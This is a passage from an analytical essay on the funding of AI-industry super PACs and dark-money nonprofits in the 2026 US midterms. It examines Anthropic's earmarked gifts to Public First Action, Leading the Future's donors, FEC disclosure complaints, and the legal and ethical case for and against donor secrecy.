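The argument also holds only if the nonprofit had enough money from other donors. The February payments began five days after Anthropic announced its gift, which might look suspicious, but Carson had told the New York Times around that time that his group had raised nearly $50 million. If that included Anthropic's $20 million, other donors had given nearly $30 million, far more than the super PACs received. A spokesperson wouldn't tell Transformer whether Carson meant the nonprofit or the super PACs. He can hardly have meant the super PACs alone, because their filings for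 the period show only a few million dollars.

The conclusion is probably right, though it assumes that Anthropic described its restriction accurately and that the nonprofit obeyed it. But "donors other than Anthropic" could include Anthropic's executives, employees or investors, who can give to both the nonprofit and the super PACs. The calculation also doesn't support Transformer's claim that these donors "declined to expose their identity". Some may have wanted secrecy, but others may have given to support the nonprofit's educational work without knowing that it would pass money to a super PAC.

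### What an earmark can't prevent

Even if none of Anthropic's money reached a super PAC, its gifts could have increased election spending. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend $16 million on public education and $14 million on elections. Anthropic then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can now move $10 million of the other donors' money from education to elections:

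| | Education | Elections | Elections as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Anthropic's gift | $16 million | $14 million | 47% |
| After Anthropic's gift | $26 million | $24 million | 48% |

The nonprofit has spent all of Anthropic's money on education, as it promised, but its election spending has still risen by $10 million. Anthropic's money enlarged the education budget, which allowed the nonprofit to spend $24 million of its other $30 million on elections while staying below the customary limit of half its total spending.

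The nonprofit could also have left its election budget at $14 million and used the whole gift for extra education. Outsiders can't tell which it did without seeing its internal budgets. So although the earmark is good evidence of where Anthropic's dollars went, it is poor evidence that they didn't affect the elections.

The distinction between education and election work isn't very clear. Public First Action ran ads telling viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer notes that the tax authorities may not count such an ad as political activity, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* page lists the nonprofit as a filer of "electioneering communications", a category for broadcast, cable and satellite ads that name a federal candidate near an election. The public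 can't tell whether Anthropic's money helped pay for any particular ad, or whether Anthropic would consider an ad like the one about Gottheimer a breach of its terms.

### Updating the sum

By 30 September, the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, about $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. That comes to about $24.3 million, more than four times Transformer's April figure. Anthropic says both its gifts carry the restriction, so the same reasoning applies to the larger sum.

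The donations to the network's super PACs that Transformer's tracker lists come to roughly $28.6 million. This total excludes about $4.35 million that Public First gave the other two super PACs, which would otherwise count twice. About 85% of the total came from the nonprofit, and most of the rest came from named individuals.

The larger sum also makes the disagreement about the $80 million matter more. If other donors gave the nonprofit $60 million, it could have sent $24.3 million to super PACs and stayed below the customary limit of half without Anthropic's help. If they gave only $40 million, $24.3 million would be about 61% of their money, and the nonprofit would have needed Anthropic's education money, or later gifts from someone else, to stay within the limit.

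### Leading the Future

The main opposing network began in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours rapid AI development, lighter regulation and a single national framework. It mostly funds two other super PACs, Think Big (for Democrats) and American Mission (for Republicans).

Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists donors to the group of that name up to 31 March 2026. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These four supplied over 99% of the $75.54 million the group had raised. NOTUS reports that the investor Ron Conway also gave Think Big $500,000.

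The Brockmans gave personally, as Amodei did to Public First, so OpenAI can say it stayed out of the elections. Not all of OpenAI's staff accepted the distinction. According to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, the New York Times obtained an internal message in which Brockman wrote that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and that he and his wife had no plans to give more.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) whose donors are mostly secret, gives money to super PACs. When Transformer compared the networks in April, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) doing so. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors are public, has its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, but the known money went from the super PAC to the nonprofit, which received $5 million in 2025.

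Citation Needed argues that the layers in Leading the Future's network obscure where the money came from. That is a fair criticism of Build American AI, which Transformer thinks almost certainly has other, undisclosed donors. It is much weaker for the super PACs, because someone who looks up Think Big finds Leading the Future, and can then look up Leading the Future and find Andreessen.

Leading the Future also received $100,000 from Perplex AI, an entity technically separate from the AI search company Perplexity. According to Transformer, Perplexity is a government contractor and so can't legally spend money on elections. The gift is tiny compared with the others, but a voter who saw "Perplex Ai Inc." in a filing wouldn't necessarily know it was connected to a government contractor.

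### The complaint about hidden payments

Super PACs must also report whom they pay. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were hiding this. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* sets out the figures:

- Think Big reported paying 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC.
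- American Mission reported paying 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on ads. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both gave mail centres as their official addresses. The Campaign Legal Center thinks it inconceivable that two new companies with no public presence provided such a wide range of services themselves. It believes they passed the work to established firms whose names the super PACs should have reported.

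Those firms could have wanted to avoid criticism for working against AI regulation. Political consultants also tend to work for one party, and might not want clients to know that they had joined a network that supports both. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they complied with the law. The shared date and the size of the payments justify an investigation, but they don't prove that Lantern and Summit Ridge did none of the work.

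The other network has had a smaller problem with its spending reports. On 1 July, the FEC asked Jobs and Democracy about reports that super PACs must file within 48 hours of certain election spending. In its *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026), the super PAC acknowledged the concern about late filing and said it had introduced new procedures. Late reports can leave voters unaware of recent spending, though they don't hide who received the money.

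### Why the published totals differ

By autumn 2026, several organisations had tried to add up the AI money in the midterms, but their totals measure different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, used FEC records and independent ratings of how close each race was. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative group Bellingcat, examined online video ads. The American broadcaster CNBC had published earlier figures in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

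| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, July | Over $200 million | Money the two main networks said they had raised |
| Campaign Legal Center, September | Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups |
| Sledge, October | $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries |
| Koltai, November | $125 million | Money that Leading the Future's network had received |

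Koltai attributes the $125 million to FEC filings. But filings up to 30 June show only about $75 million for Leading the Future, which raised nothing more that spring, according to the Washington Examiner. Unless the group received about $50 million over the summer, the larger figure probably comes from its own announcements. Announced totals can include pledges that donors have not yet paid, or money held in a nonprofit.

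The Campaign Legal Center's figure of $180 million is also higher than the named gifts to the two networks, which come to roughly $120 million: $75.5 million to Leading the Future, $40 million from Anthropic, and about $4 million from individuals to Public First's super PACs. The center may have used announced totals or included other groups. It also counted Anthropic's money together with Andreessen's. The two want very different laws, so the total isn't the budget of a single campaign.

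Even figures for a single race can differ. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Scripps puts Think Big's share at over $8 million and Citation Needed puts Jobs and Democracy's at $13.2 million, which together roughly match Sledge's total. But Transformer's tracker gives $15.03 million for Jobs and Democracy.

The super PAC told the FEC in a letter that it had bought a digital ad and received a full refund, but that the filing software still listed the original amount as election spending. The letter doesn't give the amount, so this error may explain little of the $1.8 million difference.

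### What could a Manhattan voter find out?

The race for Bores's seat is a good test of disclosure because both networks spent heavily on it. The table shows what a diligent voter could have learned by New York's primary on 23 June 2026.

| Question | Ads supporting Bores | Ads opposing Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Which group paid? | Jobs and Democracy | Think Big |
| Where did that group get most of its money? | Public First Action, a nonprofit | Leading the Future, a super PAC |
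| Who gave money to that organisation? | Anthropic, but not for elections. The others were secret. | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and Perplex AI |
| Who made the ads? | The filings named at least some suppliers | Perhaps firms that the filings didn't name, if the complaint is right |

Voters could have learned much more about who paid for the attacks on Bores than about who paid for his support. They could have learned more about the suppliers used by his supporters than about those used by his opponents, but that matters less. A voter who knows that an AI investor paid for an ad can consider the investor's motives, and learning which firm edited the video would add little.

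She couldn't have seen all of the named donors to Bores's side either. Amodei gave Public First $1 million on 4 May, and the other large gifts from AI company employees arrived between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy. The law required Public First to name Amodei, but not before the vote, and its report for that quarter came out on 15 July, three weeks after the vote. Leading the Future's big donors had already appeared in its January and April reports.

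Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters of whom said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs that AI companies or their executives back. The true effect is probably smaller, because one of the poll's sponsors campaigns for AI regulation and people don't always vote as they tell pollsters they will. The question covers both networks, since Amodei and other Anthropic staff paid for part of Public First's work.

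Most people, however, see the ads without looking up the filings. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the AI networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded both Think Big, which praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, ads from Public First Action's super PACs also appeared supportive or critical of Trump depending on the audience. Viewers had little reason to suspect that groups called Jobs and Democracy or Defending Our Values were mainly interested in AI.

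## Does secret funding weaken the case for AI transparency?

In April 2026, Transformer called it "ironic" that Public First Action wants AI companies to be more open while it conceals who funds most of its election spending. Written out as an argument, the charge goes like this:

1. Organisations that can seriously affect the public should be open to public scrutiny.
2. Public First Action relies on this principle when it demands disclosure from AI companies.
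3. Its election spending also affects the public.
4. It hides who pays for most of that spending.
5. So it breaks its own principle.

### Do the premises hold?

The principle in the first line is too broad if taken literally, because voters affect the public too, and democracies keep their ballots secret. A more defensible version is that an organisation with a lot of power should disclose what the public needs to judge how it uses that power, unless it has a good reason not to. The rest of the argument still works with this version, because a network that spent over $26 million on one year's elections has a lot of power.

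It's less clear that Public First Action relies on any such principle. When Anthropic listed the priorities it shares with the group, it wrote about showing the public that frontier companies "are responsibly managing risks". Someone can want that without thinking every powerful organisation should name its funders.

But Public First Action has asked for openness in politics as well. In February it called on candidates to make clear where they stand on AI, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Transformer also describes the group's "consistent critique" that its rival, Leading the Future, claims to want a federal standard while privately fighting any regulation. If Public First Action thinks voters should know what its rival's money is for, it can't easily claim that openness in politics isn't its concern.

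The premise that election spending matters is sound, though nobody knows how large its effect is. Alex Bores lost his primary by about four points despite the money spent on his behalf, and many observers thought the attacks on him had helped him, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter. Still, the network spent the money because it expected results. Campaign Legal Center argues that super PAC money, or its absence, can decide who can run a viable campaign and whether the winner later supports a bill.

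The claim that the group hides its funders is mostly true, since Anthropic is the only publicly known donor to the nonprofit that supplied most of its money. The group was also slow to share less sensitive facts. Its spokesperson didn't answer when Transformer asked in April how much of its money the group could spend on elections.

A limited version of the charge is therefore correct. Public First Action wants candidates and rivals to be candid with voters, but it withholds a fact that voters could use to judge its own ads.

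### Replies to the charge

Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said that the group speaks up for Americans who want AI safeguards, while "anti-regulatory voices" try to buy the election. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the group keeps its donors secret, so other people have had to defend the secrecy.

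Transformer itself raises one reply, that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes. AI disclosure helps the public judge whether a model is dangerous, while campaign disclosure helps prevent corruption and shows voters who is trying to influence them. They also cover different information. SB 53 requires Alder, the invented large developer, to describe its tests and safeguards, but not to name its investors. By strict analogy, Public First Action would only have to explain what it does with its money, and the public filings already reveal part of that.

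This reply shows that someone can support both SB 53 and donor privacy without contradiction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about openness in politics. A reader can judge Alder's biological test without knowing who owns Alder's shares. The funder's identity matters more for an ad praising a candidate, because the ad gives voters much less to go on, especially if it never mentions AI.

Another reply is that the structure is legal and common. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that it "seems pretty standard". He is right. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a nonprofit that gave at least $26 million to a cluster of Democratic super PACs weeks after it was formed. WKMS's *As he eyes presidential run, Beshear’s dark money group reports $892K haul* (2026)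 says that a nonprofit tied to Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, wrote "N/A" beside each of the 38 contributions in its filing for 2025.

But this only excuses the group. Before SB 53, an AI company could legally release a frontier model in the United States without publishing its safety tests, and supporters of the law didn't think withholding them was acceptable just because it was legal. Secret funding also has plenty of critics. A watchdog has filed a federal complaint about the nonprofit in the New York Times report. In November the Democratic National Committee voted to require candidates who want to join its 2028 presidential primary debates to pledge to denounce super PAC and dark money spending in the race.

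Pointing out that opponents also keep donors secret is an excuse, and the comparison is not quite accurate. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, can keep its donors secret, and so can Innovation Council Action, a group that supports President Trump's AI policy. But Leading the Future does its election spending mainly through super PACs whose donors are public. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of Innovation Council Action spending on federal elections.

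Donors to Public First Action may have more to fear from publicity than donors to Leading the Future, because Leading the Future's position is close to the White House's. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, criticised Anthropic, and Dario Amodei responded with a post about how much the company and the administration agreed on. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) explained that AI companies out of favour with the administration could lose government contracts and influence over policy. Since then, the government has briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models over security concerns, and the military has labelled the company a security risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

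Neither article shows that Anthropic's donations caused any of this, and Sacks's criticism came before the first gift. But the owner of a smaller company who saw Anthropic's experience could reasonably prefer to give anonymously. So could an OpenAI employee who wanted to oppose a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president.

Fear of retaliation justifies anonymity for donors who face a real danger, because the principle allows secrecy for a good reason, but it doesn't justify hiding every donor. Under SB 53, Alder has to give a reason for each passage it redacts. Public First Action could similarly publish the number of donors who asked for anonymity, the total they gave, and their general reasons. Several employees of AI companies gave to the super PACs under their own names, so at least some donors weren't deterred.

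### The right to keep donors secret

American law protects donor privacy because publicity can frighten people out of joining or funding a cause. In the 1950s Alabama tried to stop the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, from operating in the state. A state court ordered the NAACP to produce its records. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later account, the group handed over nearly everything except its membership lists, and the state court fined it $100,000. The NAACP showed that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats.

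In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the penalty. It ruled that publishing the lists would probably deter people from exercising their right to associate, and that Alabama had no reason strong enough to justify this.

The Court extended this protection in 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. California had required charities to give the state attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. The attorney general was supposed to keep the names confidential and use them to investigate fraud. The Court still struck down the requirement, six to three.

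Howe (2021), in *Divided court invalidates California donor disclosure rules*, explains that the test, called exacting scrutiny, requires the state to show a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest, and to target the rule narrowly at the problem. California had collected donors' names from charities that nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Chief Justice John Roberts saw "a dramatic mismatch" between the state's goal and its method, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) reported.

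The three dissenting justices thought the majority had extended a protection meant for people who faced violence under racial segregation to a very different situation. UC Law SF's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down California’s Charitable Donors Disclosure Law* makes the same criticism and warns that the ruling also threatens campaign finance rules.

Courts have so far treated election spending differently. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) let companies spend unlimited sums on elections, but in the same decision eight of the nine justices upheld rules that make groups say who paid for certain ads about candidates and report some of their donors. They reasoned that voters can weigh a message better if they know who is behind it. The Court left room to exempt groups that have evidence their donors face threats, but the group Citizens United had no such evidence.

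Suppose Congress wanted to reveal the name of Nora, the invented engineer who gave $1 million to a nonprofit that passed it to a super PAC. A law that made every nonprofit report every large donor would look a lot like the California rule that the Court rejected. A law that covered only money passed on for elections would be much closer to the rules the Court upheld in *Citizens United*. Nora could still ask for an exemption if she had evidence that people would threaten her.

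Knowing donors' names also helps the authorities enforce other laws. Before the network launched, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* reported transparency advocates' concern that government contractors, who may not fund federal elections, could get round the ban by giving to a nonprofit. Anthropic's restriction on its gifts addresses that concern in its own case, but the public would have no way to know if another contractor gave money without any restriction.

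Some people oppose forced disclosure even for political money. When a Democratic senator asked a conservative research group to name its donors, the group's head, Scott Walter, wrote back that "dark money" in practice means "speech that the Left wishes to silence". A law that only one party wanted could be used against the other, although the term also fits Democratic groups, including the two in Kentucky and the New York Times report.

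These cases limit what the government may force Public First Action to disclose, but they don't settle whether it should name its donors voluntarily. The group can have a constitutional right to keep their names secret and still be inconsistent when it uses that right.

### What the inconsistency proves

A critic could draw three conclusions from the group's secrecy:

- Public First Action is inconsistent.
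- People should trust what it says less.
- AI disclosure laws are a bad idea.

The secrecy supports the charge of inconsistency and is a reason for distrust in some situations, but it is almost no evidence that the laws are bad.

The case for SB 53 rests on facts about AI companies, above all that they know a lot about their models that outsiders don't. Those facts would not change if Public First Action published its full donor list. The California working group made much the same case in June 2025, before Public First Action existed.

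Using the group's hypocrisy as an argument against the laws is also inconsistent. A critic who blames the group for being closed has to accept that powerful organisations should be open, so she can't reject the laws because the group failed to live up to that principle. Transformer doesn't make this mistake, since it argues that the group should disclose more.

The secrecy is slight evidence that disclosure has drawbacks. If even people who campaign for openness find it inconvenient, AI companies may also have real reasons to dislike it. But a donor who worries about losing her job has a different problem from a company that has to summarise a safety test.

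Funding matters more when readers can't check the group's claims themselves. Suppose the group claimed, without publishing its calculation, that a yearly audit would cost a developer only $200,000. If a large donor owned a firm that sold audits, readers should discount the figure. If the group published the calculation, readers could check the arithmetic and the assumptions, and the donor's identity would matter much less.

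Secret funding makes an estimate harder to judge than openly biased funding does. A reader who knows that an auditor paid for the estimate can guess that it is too low, but a reader who doesn't know who paid can't tell whether it is too low, too high or accurate.

Donors can also influence what a group leaves out. A campaign could make only true statements and still avoid asking for a rule that would hurt its largest funder. To notice the omission, a reader has to know who the funder is and compare the group's proposals with what other experts recommend.

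### Does Anthropic back rules that favour Anthropic?

Anthropic is the only large donor to the nonprofit that anyone can test in this way, because it announced its gifts. Citation Needed reports a suspicion that the company pushes policies to benefit its business. In The Wall Street Journal's version, as PYMNTS summarises it, Anthropic wants regulation to hinder its competitors. Anthropic wrote in February that the policies were not for its own benefit and would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

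Some evidence supports the charge. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed a framework that the company described as similar to its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would therefore have had little to change, while a rival that had published nothing would have had more to do. Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake, since Campaign Legal Center puts its value at close to $1 trillion and it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

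The evidence is stronger for other parts of its agenda than for transparency. When Anthropic announced its second gift in July, it also asked for tighter export controls on AI chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. Both policies would directly protect Anthropic from foreign competitors. They may be good policies, but Anthropic is likely to favor them more than a neutral expert would.

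Several facts count against the charge. Anthropic wants disclosure rules to cover only developers of the most powerful models, so the rules would do little to keep out start-ups. Its main rivals are rich enough to comply easily. The same 2025 proposal noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar policies, so the rules would have given Anthropic little advantage over them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* has since called for public accountability, transparency and independent oversight. This makes it less likely that such rules favour Anthropic in particular, though they could still suit all the large companies.

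Anthropic has also asked for things that could hurt it. In July it said that "transparency alone is insufficient". It wanted governments to verify companies' safety claims, fine companies that act unsafely, and eventually have a way to slow or block dangerous models. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, so its models would be among the most likely to be blocked. A cynic could reply that Anthropic risks little by asking for strict rules while Congress is unlikely to pass them.

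The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has nearly the opposite worry. Its paper *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* warns that weak regulation could legitimise the industry and let it carry on as usual. The institute is especially worried about a federal law that requires basic disclosure and stops states from going further. On this view, disclosure rules suit companies because the rules require so little of them.

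The two criticisms are hard to combine, because a rule that barely affects how companies behave won't do much to hinder Anthropic's rivals. It could still burden a company just above the revenue threshold, but such a company isn't Anthropic's main competitor. AI Now's objection also applies less to Anthropic's stated position than to some other federal proposals, since Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

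The charge seems weak as an explanation of Anthropic's support for transparency but plausible for some of its other requests. Nobody outside the company can determine its motives. Legislators can more usefully examine the details where Anthropic's interests and the public's could differ, such as where the thresholds fall and how hard it is for a government to stop a release.

They can't do the same for the nonprofit's secret donors. A donor doesn't have to work in AI to have a large financial interest in it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth about $500 million and transferred it to his charity in 2025. There is no evidence that he has given anything to Public First Action. But if a major donor owned shares in an AI company,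 voters would want to know.

### What would consistency take?

Public First Action could deal with the charge in at least three ways, and none of them would be free.

| Option | What voters would learn | Main cost to the group | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name everyone who gives the nonprofit more than a set sum | Who its large donors are, including those who fund only education | Some donors would give less or stop | The people behind a donor that is itself a nonprofit |
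| Have donors give election money directly to the super PACs | Who pays for the election work | It couldn't use secret gifts for elections | Who funds the education work |
| Campaign for a law on donor disclosure | Nothing until the law passed, then the donors of every group it covered | Time, money and perhaps Republican allies | Whatever the law exempted |

If the group named its donors voluntarily, it would have to choose a threshold. Maryland's law, described in *Soros-Funded PAC Disclosed $122 Million in a Maryland Filing* (Phillips, 2026), offers a model. It requires certain political organisations, including 501(c)(4) groups, to register once they spend more than $6,000 on politics in the state in an election cycle, and to identify donors who give $10,000 or more. Their first report must go back two years.

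Existing donors may have given because the group promised to keep their names private, and it would be wrong to break that promise. The group could ask them for permission to disclose their names and apply the new rule to future gifts. Some names may come out anyway. Reporters identified a few donors to the Beshear group from the donors' own filings, including Everytown for Gun Safety, which had reported giving it $100,000.

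Direct giving would probably achieve the most for the least trouble. The group could tell donors that it would use gifts to the nonprofit only for education, and that anyone who wanted to help candidates should give to a super PAC, as Amodei and several other employees of AI companies already have. People who fund research or polling, for whom the case for secrecy is better, could keep their privacy. The network would lose donors who want to influence elections anonymously, which could hurt it because most of its election money has come through the nonprofit. Voters might still learn some names too late, as they did with Amodei's gift before the Manhattan primary.

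A disclosure law would also bind Leading the Future's allies, so it wouldn't put Public First Action at a disadvantage. But it would distract the group from AI, and it could divide a network that works with both parties. The Maryland example also shows the limits of such laws. Democracy PAC, a super PAC funded by George Soros and organisations he created, reported $122 million in gifts there, all from an investment company and a nonprofit. Readers who didn't know who was behind them would have had to look further to find out.
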